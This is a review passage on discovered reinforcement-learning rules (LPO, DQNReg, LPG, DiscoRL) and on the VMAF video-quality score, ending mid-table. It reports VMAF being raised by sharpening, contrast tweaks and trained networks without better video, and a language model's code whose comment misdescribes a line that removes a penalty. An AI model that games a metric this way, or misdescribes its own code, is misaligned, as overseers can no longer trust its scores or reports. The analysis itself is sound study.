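Lu and colleagues started the search near PPO by adding PPO's drift to the network's output. If PPO's drift had been the best possible, the network's output could have stayed at zero. They also ran a search from scratch on several robots. This search rediscovered something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and the resulting drift performed much worse than LPO. Both drifts met the same theoretical conditions, so those conditions can't explain why LPO performed better.

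### What the plots showed

The drift depends only on $r$ and $A$, so Lu and colleagues could show all of its behaviour on one coloured map. The map gives the slope of the whole objective with respect to $r$ for each combination of $r$ and $A$. Where the slope is positive, training makes the action more likely.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* identifies two features of LPO that appeared consistently and seemed to contribute most to performance. The first, "rollback", concerns actions with a negative advantage. PPO stops lowering such an action's probability once the ratio falls to $1-\epsilon$. LPO also pushes the probability back up if the ratio falls much below that point, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor.

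The second feature, "cautious optimism", concerns actions with a positive advantage. PPO abruptly stops raising an action's probability once the ratio of its new to old probability reaches $1+\epsilon$, while LPO keeps raising it, but more and more weakly, and eventually stops for actions with extreme advantages. Lu and colleagues suggest that extreme values may come from errors in the advantage estimates.

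Both features should spread probability over more actions. As expected, policies trained with LPO on Ant stayed more random throughout training than those trained with PPO. Engineers often add a separate bonus for randomness to encourage exploration, and LPO has a similar effect without one.

The map also had sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Lu and colleagues could not explain them, but adding them to the formula did not improve its performance. They suspect the spikes are mostly a by-product of the network's design.

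### The formula and its results

The Discovered Policy Optimisation drift is

$$f = \max\big(0,\ u - c\,\tanh(u/c)\big)$$

If the advantage is positive or zero, $u = (r-1)A$ and $c = 2$. If it is negative, $u = A\log r$ and $c = 0.6$. Because tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones, the drift is almost zero for small changes and grows for larger ones.

The next table gives new calculations of the slope of the full objective, $rA - f$, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ for PPO.

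| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| +4 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

The second and third rows show cautious optimism. Once an action's probability has doubled, an advantage of 4 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1. The last row shows rollback, where the slope is positive for a bad action whose probability has halved.

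Lu and colleagues describe LPO's rollback as starting at roughly $1-\epsilon$, but in the formula the starting point depends on the advantage. It is 0.56 for an advantage of −1 and 0.70 for −2. It reaches 0.80 only at an advantage of about −4, which is rare because the program rescales advantages to a standard size.

Even so, the formula matched LPO in Brax, and both outperformed PPO in most of the environments. The comparison used ten runs per environment, with hyperparameters chosen for PPO. Only Ant had been part of the search, so the other robots were a held-out test. The results were published as learning curves, without a table of scores. Lu and colleagues also compared the three methods on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, after tuning the hyperparameters for PPO. They conclude that the new methods transfer to unseen settings.

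The experiment is good evidence that the two features are enough to produce LPO's improvement. It doesn't show whether both are necessary, because Lu and colleagues did not test each one alone. They also did not test whether PPO with a suitable bonus for randomness would do equally well, and they warn that LPO may be overfitted to details of Brax's PPO code.

### Formulas that were readable from the start

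Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over formulas directly, so their results needed no translation. They started from deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network estimates $Q$, the total reward that will follow an action. DQN compares $Q$ with a target $Y$, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the best next action, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The loss is $\delta^2$, where $\delta = Q - Y$.

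Each search evaluated about 20,000 programs in three days. When a search began with random programs and tested them on two tasks, it rediscovered the DQN loss. With only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it found the same loss without the discount factor, which apparently wasn't needed there.

The searches that began with DQN produced two losses that Co-Reyes and colleagues singled out. The simpler one, DQNReg, is

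$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q$$

It matched or beat DQN on all the small control and grid tasks. It also did well on four Atari games, although the search had used no games with images. In RoadRunner, for example, it scored 65,516 to DQN's 39,544. The DQN scores came from an earlier paper.

Co-Reyes and colleagues explain both losses as ways to keep $Q$ low. DQN tends to overestimate future rewards, and earlier research had found that this harms learning. When the team compared the estimates with correct values from hand-designed optimal policies, DQNReg's were too low and stayed too low to the end of training. The estimates from double DQN, an older remedy for overestimation, eventually became accurate. Avoiding overestimation therefore doesn't fully explain why DQNReg did better.

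A little algebra suggests another reason. Training treats $Y$ as fixed, so adding $0.1Q$ has the same effect as replacing the loss with

$$\big(Q - (Y - 0.05)\big)^2$$

Since $Y$ includes the reward just received, DQNReg is exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from the reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers the estimated value of a 20-step route by 0.91, which is large in grid tasks where reaching the goal earns 1. The penalty favours shorter routes. It may also encourage exploration, because actions the agent has tried lose value compared with untried ones.

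This version of the formula also predicts that, in a task with a reward of less than 0.05 per step, an agent trained with DQNReg would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest tuning the constant 0.1 for each environment. In their list of evaluated programs, constants of 0.1 and 0.2 scored almost the same (3.907 and 3.905), while 1 scored 2.8 and plain DQN scored 2.28.

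The second loss, DQNClipped, is harder to follow:

$$L = \max\big[Q,\ \delta^2 + Y\big] + \max\big[\delta,\ \gamma\,(\max_a Q_{\text{targ}})^2\big]$$

Here $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is the estimate for the next step. Co-Reyes and colleagues split the formula into four cases and counted how often each applied during training. About 95% of the time it behaved like the ordinary DQN loss. Another case, which only pushes $Q$ down, was more common early in training.

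They say this case applies when $Q$ becomes too large. The condition in the first half of the formula is narrower, because $Q$ exceeds $\delta^2 + Y$ only when $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. A larger overestimate gets the ordinary squared loss.

Searching over formulas does not always produce one that people can understand. Co-Reyes and colleagues repeated the DQNReg search ten times, and four runs reached the top score. Two of these found DQNReg, and the other two found algorithms that the researchers describe as less interpretable.

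### Networks, formulas and language models compared

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared several ways to find a learning rule. They evolved neural networks, then tried to turn them into formulas by symbolic distillation, in which a program evolves formulas until their outputs closely match the network's on artificial inputs. They also trained new networks, of the same size or smaller, to copy the originals. Separately, they asked a language model, o3-mini, to write rules as code, using the method that produced DiscoPOP.

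They tested these methods on LPO and four other rules. Three are versions of an optimiser, which decides how to change an agent's weights after the loss is calculated. The fourth, LPG, replaces most of the update rule. For LPO and the simpler optimisers, they ran one search on Ant and another on four MinAtar games. They then tested the resulting rules on ten environments, including other robots and a survival game.

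| Rule | Inputs | Best on search tasks | Best on new tasks | Symbolic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, from two quantities | Network and its copies | Language model | About as good as the network |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | Language model | Language model | Poor |
| OPEN optimiser | About 20 | Network and same-size copy | Network and same-size copy | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20, over time | Network | Language model | Not tried |
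| LPG | 19, over time | Not compared | Copied networks | Not tried |

Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved performance on new tasks, perhaps because the copy left out some overfitted detail, but copying into a smaller network was riskier. Copying failed for OPEN with memory. This version carries information through a whole training run, but the copies learned from sequences of only 20 or 100 steps.

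The language model needed a good rule to start from, and Goldie and colleagues had none for LPG. For the optimisers, it also benefited from a learning rate tuned for each environment, including the new ones. Its best rule for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser it started from.

The failed formulas are informative because people can read them. The formula for OPEN from the search on Ant simplifies to changing each weight by about −0.0004 plus some noise. It does not use the direction of the gradient, so it moves every weight the same way whether or not that reduces the loss. A formula for the simple optimiser begins with the constant $0.00030/\sin(\cos(\text{relu}(-0.06)))$, which is about 0.00036. Goldie and colleagues rate symbolic distillation as only moderately interpretable because such constants make it hard to see what a formula does.

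Even a successful formula can lose an important property. The one distilled from LPO after the MinAtar search contains the term

$$\tanh\left(\frac{(r-1)A}{\max(1.74,\ A-\log r)}\right)$$

For an advantage of 1, the formula's slope at $r = 1$ is 0.57, but Mirror Learning's theoretical guarantee requires a slope of zero. The original network had this guarantee built in, but the formula lost it because the distillation program optimised only for matching the network's outputs. The formula still performed about as well as the network.

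The language model's code for LPO is easier to read. The best function from the Ant search is a squared penalty that begins once $\log r$ passes PPO's limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it pushes a bad action's probability back up when the ratio falls below about 0.60. It also gradually weakens the push on good actions. Both are versions of features that Lu and colleagues had found in their plots. The function scored 0.975 on Ant, only slightly above PPO's 0.970.

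The last line of the function from the MinAtar search multiplies the penalty by the advantage and replaces negative results with zero. This removes the penalty for every action with a negative advantage, so nothing limits how far training can lower that action's probability. The code comment describes the line only as enforcing non-negativity.

### Why LPO could become a formula

Two quantities are few enough to plot. Testing ten values of each takes 100 calculations, while testing every combination of ten values for 20 inputs would take $10^{20}$. Memory adds more variables, and Goldie and colleagues estimate that distilling one of their rules with memory over 20 steps would involve more than 380. Lu and colleagues deliberately left out other inputs, such as training progress, partly because these would have made the drift harder to analyse. Including them might have produced a rule that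 worked better but that nobody could interpret.

The search also changed only one part of PPO, its drift function. The method still estimated advantages and updated the policy as PPO does, and the network started close to PPO's own drift, so Lu and colleagues had to explain only how LPO differed from PPO. DiscoRL, a rule stored in a neural network that replaces much more of the algorithm, has not been reduced to a formula.

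Mirror Learning helped readers interpret the network's output because they knew in advance that it was a penalty for change, that it must be zero at $r = 1$, and that its slope shows which changes it discourages. *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent* (2024) describes a similar search within a related theory. The learned function beat two standard choices on five held-out grid worlds, although agents trained with it learned more slowly at first. The theory also gave two quantities to measure when trying to explain the result, the error in the value estimates and the distance between successive policies.

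### Using readable code to diagnose a search

Language models can now change several parts of an algorithm at once while keeping the result readable. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used one to rewrite up to five parts of three standard algorithms, including PPO and DQN. The best programs improved on their starting points in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but some of those starting points were weak. When the researchers reran nine of the searches from stronger public code, the median gain was only 2.6%.

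Nearly all the best programs replaced the squared error in the value estimates with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. One exception was the program for Ant, which kept the squared error, left three parts unchanged, and improved the score by only 1.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the search had explored too little, not that the task had no room for improvement. Starting from stronger code raised the gain to 27.3%. This supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show that keeping the squared error caused the small gain, because the whole starting program was different.

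The code also helped explain which programs transferred. Li and colleagues tried four programs on eight other tasks each. Three improved results on six or seven tasks, but the fourth, from a walking task, improved them on only two. Its code changed the training rule at fixed step numbers, while the programs that transferred better used the fraction of training completed or adjusted their thresholds to the errors that occurred during training.

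## DiscoRL: a learning rule stored in a neural network

DiscoRL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a method for discovering reinforcement-learning rules. Each rule it finds is a neural network that sets targets for an agent to train towards. Agents trained with the first of these rules scored higher on 57 Atari games than agents trained with any earlier published rule. The researchers identified some of the information in the rule's internal signals, but nobody has explained why the rule works. When other researchers later tested a released version in new conditions, it sometimes did badly even on games used in the search.

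### Two forerunners

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a loss function in the form of a neural network that calculates the loss from the agent's recent experience. The outer loop used evolution strategies, as did the later search for LPO. On most tasks the loss network doesn't receive the reward, so its measure of progress has to come from the agent's observations and actions. To get the search started, the researchers mixed in a standard loss such as PPO's, then gradually reduced its share to zero.

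OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, described a test of the loss on a target unlike those used in the search. The search had used simulated four-legged "ants" whose targets were always in the right half of an arena. New ants trained with the same loss, now frozen, learned to reach a target in the left half. Ants trained by a rival method, which learned an adaptable policy rather than a loss, kept walking right. But OpenAI thought the ant loss was unlikely to work at all on a very different task, such as the game Space Invaders.

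*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presents Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a rule intended to work across very different tasks. Most reinforcement-learning methods train the agent to estimate future reward with a value function, but LPG does not require this. The agent outputs its policy and a prediction $y$, a set of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning, and the search determines how they are used.

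LPG is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. It reads the agent's experience backwards, so later events can affect the targets for earlier steps. For each step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

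The first term makes the chosen action $a$ more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves the prediction towards its target, weighted by $\alpha_y$. LPG receives only quantities such as the reward, the predictions and the probability of the chosen action, not the agent's observations, so the same rule can train agents in unrelated environments.

To find out what $y$ represented, Oh and colleagues held an agent's policy fixed in a grid world and let only its predictions change. Some predictions became large near rewards and then spread to neighbouring squares, much as value estimates do. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. If square B is worth 10 and square A leads to B, the estimate for A can rise before the agent has collected any reward. The search had produced its own versions of value estimates and bootstrapping.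 A variant that was given an ordinary value function, and had to learn only how to update the policy, did much worse. The search used only small grid worlds and other toy tasks, but LPG could also train agents to play Atari games.

### How a DiscoRL agent learns

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended this approach to complex games. A DiscoRL agent has five outputs:

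- $\pi(s)$, its policy in situation $s$
- $y(s)$, a prediction with no assigned meaning
- $z(s,a)$, a second prediction with no assigned meaning, made separately for each action
- $q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action
- $p(s,a)$, a forecast of what its policy will be one step later.

The agent plays for a while, and the rule, which the researchers call the meta-network, reads the outputs, the rewards and the points where episodes ended. It then produces the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent's loss is

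$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta(s)) + D(\hat y, y_\theta(s)) + D(\hat z, z_\theta(s,a)) + L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$, whose meanings people chose. Suppose an agent goes left and right equally often, and the target is to go left 70% of the time. The first term is then 0.08, and it falls to zero as the policy approaches 70%.

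The formula is easy to read, but how well the rule works depends on how the meta-network chooses the targets, which the formula doesn't show. The released network contains 754,778 numbers, about 650 times as many as LPO had, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a version converted for other software. The prediction $y$ alone has 600 entries, and part of the network's memory lasts for an agent's whole training run. The rule is therefore far too complex to plot as LPO was, and symbolic distillation is unlikely to work.

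### How the search adjusts the rule

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it teaches agents nothing useful. Many agents train in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The outer loop then estimates how a small change in the meta-network's weights $\eta$ would change the agents' weights, and how that would change their total reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

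For example, suppose that raising one weight in the meta-network by 0.01 would raise one of an agent's weights by 0.002, and that this second change would add 10 points to the agent's total reward. The search would then raise the meta-network's weight. The full calculation adds up such effects over every weight of every agent.

The search follows these effects through 20 successive agent updates. Longer chains need more memory. With this limit, the search gets no direct signal about effects that take more than 20 updates to appear, although an agent's training lasts far longer.

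Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games and called the resulting rule Disco57. The search used 128 agents and ran for 64 hours on 1,024 Google TPUv3 cores. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each. Each run is more informative than it would be with evolution strategies, because gradients show directly which way to change every weight.

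### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar games

Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari games, higher than any published hand-designed rule had reached, including MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game and takes longer to run. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games can't dominate it.

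The search had used the same 57 games, so this result doesn't show that the rule works elsewhere. Disco57 was also tested on games the search hadn't used. It outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, its score would have placed third in a 2021 competition, and it didn't use the hand-designed subtasks or extra rewards that people often add for such games.

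A second search added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks called DMLab-30, for a total of 103 environments. The resulting rule, Disco103, was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although the search had included neither environment. Oh and colleagues conclude that more varied environments produce better rules. But the second search also used 206 agents and nearly twice as much computing time, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

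A comparison in which the researchers changed less gives stronger evidence that environments matter. When they ran the search on 57 grid worlds instead of 57 Atari games, the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. Searches in which the agent lacked the unassigned predictions $y$ and $z$ also produced a weaker rule, as did searches in which it lacked the value estimate $q$. DiscoRL therefore still relies on value estimates, one of the main concepts that people had already developed.

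### What the predictions carry information about

To study Disco57's predictions, Oh and colleagues first plotted the confidence of $y$ during play. Confidence is high when most of the probability is on a few categories. In Ms Pac-Man, it often spiked shortly before a large reward. In Breakout, it tended to spike before moments when the agent strongly preferred one action.

They also made gradient maps, which show how strongly each output responds to small changes in each part of the screen. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the policy responded most to nearby enemies and the value estimate to the scoreboard. The discovered predictions responded most to enemies further away, which would matter only later.

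Pictures from a few games could be misleading, so the researchers also trained probes, which are separate networks that predict some quantity from one of the agent's outputs. If a probe succeeds, the output must contain information about that quantity. Probes given the discovered predictions were better at forecasting large rewards than probes given the policy or the value estimate. They were also better at forecasting the policy's future entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions.

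To test how the meta-network uses the predictions, the researchers altered the agent's prediction at a later step and measured how much the target for the current step changed. It changed strongly, so Disco57, like LPG, uses bootstrapping. They then trained agents on Ms Pac-Man, first with this bootstrapping blocked and then with the predictions removed from the rule's inputs altogether. Performance fell substantially in both cases.

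### What remains unexplained

These tests give good evidence that the predictions contain information about coming events that the policy and value estimate largely lack, and that the rule depends on the predictions. They don't show that the rule uses this information, because a probe can detect information that the meta-network doesn't use, and removing a whole prediction doesn't show which part of its content was useful. A test that removed only the information about future entropy would come closer to an explanation.

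Some of the fall in performance on Ms Pac-Man may also come from unfamiliar inputs, because the meta-network always received the predictions during the search. The separate search without $y$ and $z$ avoids this problem because its rule never had them, and that rule also did worse. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the predictions help, but these results don't explain why an agent would benefit from predicting how uncertain its own choices will be.

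The analysis also gives little basis for predicting when the rule will fail. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's explanation of Baikal-like losses led them to expect better resistance to adversarial attacks, which they could then test. Knowing that a prediction tends to spike before a reward doesn't lead to a similar testable expectation. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) lists what each signal represents as an open question. Another is whether the rules would work for robots, since the strongest evidence comes from games with a fixed list of possible actions.

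### Tests of the rule's memory

Google DeepMind released Disco103, but the earlier analysis of the predictions used Disco57. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) studied the part of Disco103's memory that persists across updates. Most experiments used versions of Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball.

Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it can disrupt a learning rule suited to rewards of a certain size. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, agents scored at least 0.8 at all seven sizes tested. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they reached 0.8 only at the original size and above, so the memory seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards. However, a later experiment at the smallest size used apparently the same settings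 but different graphics processors, and agents with normal memory averaged only 0.68. The smallest reward size at which the rule works well is therefore evidently uncertain.

Luo then started new agents, whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001, with memories copied from other agents.

| Source of the copied memory | Memory free to change | Memory held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same small rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
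| Agents with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

An unsuitable memory was most harmful when the rule couldn't update it. Because this experiment changed the memory directly, it gives better evidence of a cause than a probe would, but it explains only one part of the rule's behaviour in one small game.

Another experiment reversed the agent's controls halfway through training. Disco103 and DQN both train on stored experience, but DQN's store was larger, so it kept learning for longer from moves made with the old controls. This helps explain why Disco103 at first seemed to recover much better. The next table shows the difference in average score after the reversal.

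| DQN's stored experience | Disco103's lead over DQN |
|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.52 |
| 28,672 steps, as for Disco103 | −0.09 |
| 100,000 steps, erased at the reversal | −0.32 |

The apparent advantage came from how DQN was set up. When Luo moved the reward instead of reversing the controls, Disco103 kept a small lead of 0.07 when the two stores were the same size, but fell behind when DQN's store was erased.

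Luo also tried to train agents on the full Atari version of Pong, one of the 57 games on which Disco103 was discovered. All 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score, and in a check after a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to the screen. Luo did not identify the cause of the failure. The result shows that the rule can fail completely on a game used to discover it, but it doesn't contradict the published scores, because Luo's agents and training budget differed from the original ones.

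### A comparison on six small tasks

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN on two simple control tasks and four Atari games. The agents were small networks trained for 4 million steps. In the Atari games, they read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The table shows scores averaged over five agents, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
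| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse on four of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual agents. On Breakout, it barely beat a meta-network with random weights, which scored 1.4. The search for Disco103 had included all four Atari games. DiscoRL's published Atari scores are far above what DQN, a 2015 algorithm, can reach, so the rule's advantage seems to depend on conditions closer to those of the original experiments, which used large networks, images and about 200 million steps per game. Gaspard also used the same learning rate for Disco103 on every task, and a different one might have worked better.

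Gaspard's main aim was to discover a new rule with DiscoRL's method, using 16 games generated by random neural networks. The search took about 616 GPU-hours. Agents trained with the new rule did better than agents trained with its random starting point on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on all six tasks in the table. The rule may have needed more training, since the search used only 225 million agent steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. The result therefore doesn't confirm that artificial games make poor training material.

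### Several agents learning at once

The search that found Disco103 trained each agent alone, in an environment with fixed rules. If a partner is learning too, its behaviour keeps changing, partly in response to the agent. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in this situation in more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs. They mainly compared it with MAPPO, a standard version of PPO for teams.

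Without adaptation to the new setting, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs across three simple tasks. On one, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, it did better than a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently.

A flocking task showed a more specific weakness. Two agents fly together, and one can shelter the other from the wind. In the normal condition, both learned from their shared flights. In a second condition, the partner learned just as much, but from flights in a separate copy of the environment, so it did not adapt to the agent. Luo and Li also varied the strength of the sheltering effect. The table shows average scores over training.

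| Sheltering effect | Disco103, shared | Disco103, separate | MAPPO, shared | MAPPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Normal | 0.31 | −0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 times normal | 0.30 | −0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Unlike MAPPO, Disco103 depended heavily on having a partner that adapted to it. Luo and Li emphasise that this dependence grows as the physical link between the agents gets stronger. But the gap in the first row, where the sheltering effect is switched off, is already more than half the largest gap, so most of the dependence must come from something else.

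Longer training helped Disco103 on a navigation task in which both agents have to reach their goals. After 131,000 steps it was far behind MAPPO. After a million steps its average reward, a proxy for finishing the task, was slightly higher (1.83 compared with MAPPO's 1.74), but its teams completed the task in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Luo and Li suggest that the agents had learned a compromise that kept them close to their goals.

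In the cooking game Overcooked, whether MAPPO or Disco103 scored higher depended on the partner. Teams that had trained together scored 18.5 with MAPPO and 2.8 with Disco103. When Luo and Li paired the same agents with ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO's average fell to 3.0, while Disco103's was 10.0. MAPPO's agents had learned fixed routes around the small kitchen, and they and their new partners blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103.

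Luo and Li take this as a sign that Disco103 keeps agents flexible, but a less favourable explanation is possible. Before any training, the agents scored about 13 with the unfamiliar partners, some of which could already cook competently. Training lowered this score for both kinds of agent, though less for those trained with Disco103. Those agents had also learned much less about cooking, so perhaps they got in their partners' way less.

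The proposed explanations are tentative. Luo and Li argue that a rule discovered with single agents can't account for how its agent's changes affect a partner's learning, which is plausible. They also report that constantly changing partners make one of the agent's predictions almost uniform, with an entropy of 8.485 nats over 600 categories. But the maximum entropy for 600 categories is $\ln 600$, or 6.40, so this figure can't be right for the output they describe. A more useful result is that the agents' policies became less random when the extra prediction training was switched off, which suggests that the predictions help keep agents exploring even when they forecast little.

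Luo and Li also tested whether an early measurement could help predict how well an agent would work with unfamiliar partners after a million steps. They made a small artificial change to the agent's actions and measured how strongly its effects returned through the partner's learning. Adding this measurement to a forecast based on early scores and other simple statistics did not make the forecast noticeably more accurate on either of the two tasks.

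## VMAF: a learned video quality score that can be raised without better video

VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) predicts how good a compressed video will look to viewers. Netflix published it in 2016 and uses it to decide how to compress films and series. Netflix fitted VMAF to people's ratings instead of finding it by search, and it matches those ratings much better than older metrics such as PSNR do. But sharpening a video or raising its contrast can add many points to the score even when viewers see no improvement. Netflix released a version that limits this effect. In 2026, researchers trained neural networks to raise that version's score, and the score rose while the pictures filled with lines and checkerboard patterns.

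### How Netflix built the score

To send a film over the internet, an encoder compresses it, which discards some detail, and a decoder on the viewer's device rebuilds the picture. For decades engineers judged the result mainly by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which averages the squared pixel errors and puts the result on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

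PSNR counts all errors of the same size equally, but people notice some much more than others. *Toward A Practical Perceptual Video Quality Metric* (Li, Aaron and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two clips that both scored about 31 decibels (dB), which corresponds to a typical error of 7 brightness levels out of 255. Viewers rated the clip of a crowd 82 out of 100 and the clip of a fox 27.

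Netflix made about 300 compressed or lower-resolution versions of short clips. Viewers watched each original followed by a damaged version and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (not noticeable). Netflix rescaled the ratings so that the original counted as 100.

*SpatioTemporal Feature Integration and Model Fusion for Full Reference Video Quality Assessment* (Bampis, Li and Bovik, 2018) describes the six numbers VMAF calculates for each frame. Four are visual information fidelity (VIF) scores, each of which estimates how much of the original's information survives at a different level of detail. The fifth, the detail loss metric (DLM), measures how much visible detail survives. The sixth is the average change in brightness between neighbouring frames, a rough measure of motion.

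A person can read all six measures, because each has a published formula. The regression model that combines them is much harder to read. It compares a frame's six numbers, $x$, with those of stored training clips, $x_i$, and adds up weighted contributions:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$$

Anyone can print the weights $w_i$, but no single weight shows how many points the score will drop for a given loss of detail, because the drop also depends on the other five numbers.

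The next table shows the rank correlation between each metric and viewers' ratings in Netflix's launch tests. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and VQM-VFD is an earlier learned metric.

| Clips | PSNR | SSIM | VQM-VFD | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, held out from the fit | 0.746 | 0.603 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| LIVE | 0.416 | 0.658 | 0.763 | 0.690 |
| VQEG HD3 | 0.772 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
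| LIVE Mobile | 0.632 | 0.664 | 0.770 | 0.872 |

On Netflix's own clips, DLM alone reached 0.948, so one readable measure provided nearly all of the accuracy there.

VMAF did worse on kinds of damage that were missing from its training data. On a set of clips that included added noise and transmission errors, Bampis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.614 for VMAF, 0.698 for SSIM and 0.579 for PSNR.

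### Raising the score by changing the picture

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues at Moscow State University altered four clips before compressing them (*Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, 2019). They used two ordinary photo-editing operations. Unsharp masking sharpens a picture by exaggerating contrast at edges, and histogram equalisation spreads brightness values over a wider range. A genetic algorithm searched for the best settings for each clip.

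On one clip, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening did not raise the VMAF score of another clip, which already had strong contrast. The researchers thought the altered frames looked almost the same as the originals, but they did not ask viewers to compare them.

In a follow-up from the same university, *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tuned a wider range of operations on 618 videos. The most effective was a form of histogram equalisation that works on small areas of the picture. It raised VMAF scores by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. Gains that large appear only when the software's usual upper limit of 100 is switched off. With the limit on, an uncompressed clip that already scores about 97 can gain very little, so the trick matters mainly for compressed video. The gains persisted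 after compression.

The researchers then showed 114 people pairs of clips and asked which looked better. Viewers chose the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons with altered versions, although the alterations had raised VMAF by 46% on average. Siniukov and colleagues conclude that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but the result is equally consistent with a mild preference for the original.

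Viewers ranked one kind of tone mapping, which redistributes brightness across the picture, first, above even the original. They ranked a combination of sharpening and brightness correction last. Yet both raised VMAF by almost the same amount over the six clips, an average of 36 points for the tone mapping and 35 for the combination. (The published average for tone mapping is 37, but the individual figures give 36.)

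### The "no enhancement gain" version

Zhi Li, one of VMAF's developers, traced the problem to its readable parts in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (2020). VIF treats each small patch of the compressed picture as the original patch multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise. For a single patch, the formula is roughly

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 S}{V+N}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{S}{N}\right)}$$

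where $S$ is the strength of the original detail, $V$ is the added noise, and $N$ is a fixed amount of noise that stands for the limits of human vision. Suppose $S$ is 100 times $N$ and there is no added noise. If compression weakens the detail to $g = 0.8$, VIF is 0.90. An exact copy gives 1. If someone raises the contrast by half, so that $g = 1.5$, VIF is 1.17, as if the altered patch carried more of the original's information than the original does.

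DLM normally doesn't count detail beyond what the original had, with an exception for contrast. If the horizontal and vertical detail keep nearly the same proportions as in the original, DLM counts all of the detail, including any excess.

The "no enhancement gain" version, VMAF NEG, limits $g$ to 1 and stops DLM from counting the excess. Li compared the two versions on one frame of a test video, with the score's upper limit of 100 switched off. The last two rows use an AV1 video encoder whose "VMAF mode" alters the picture before compressing it.

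| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
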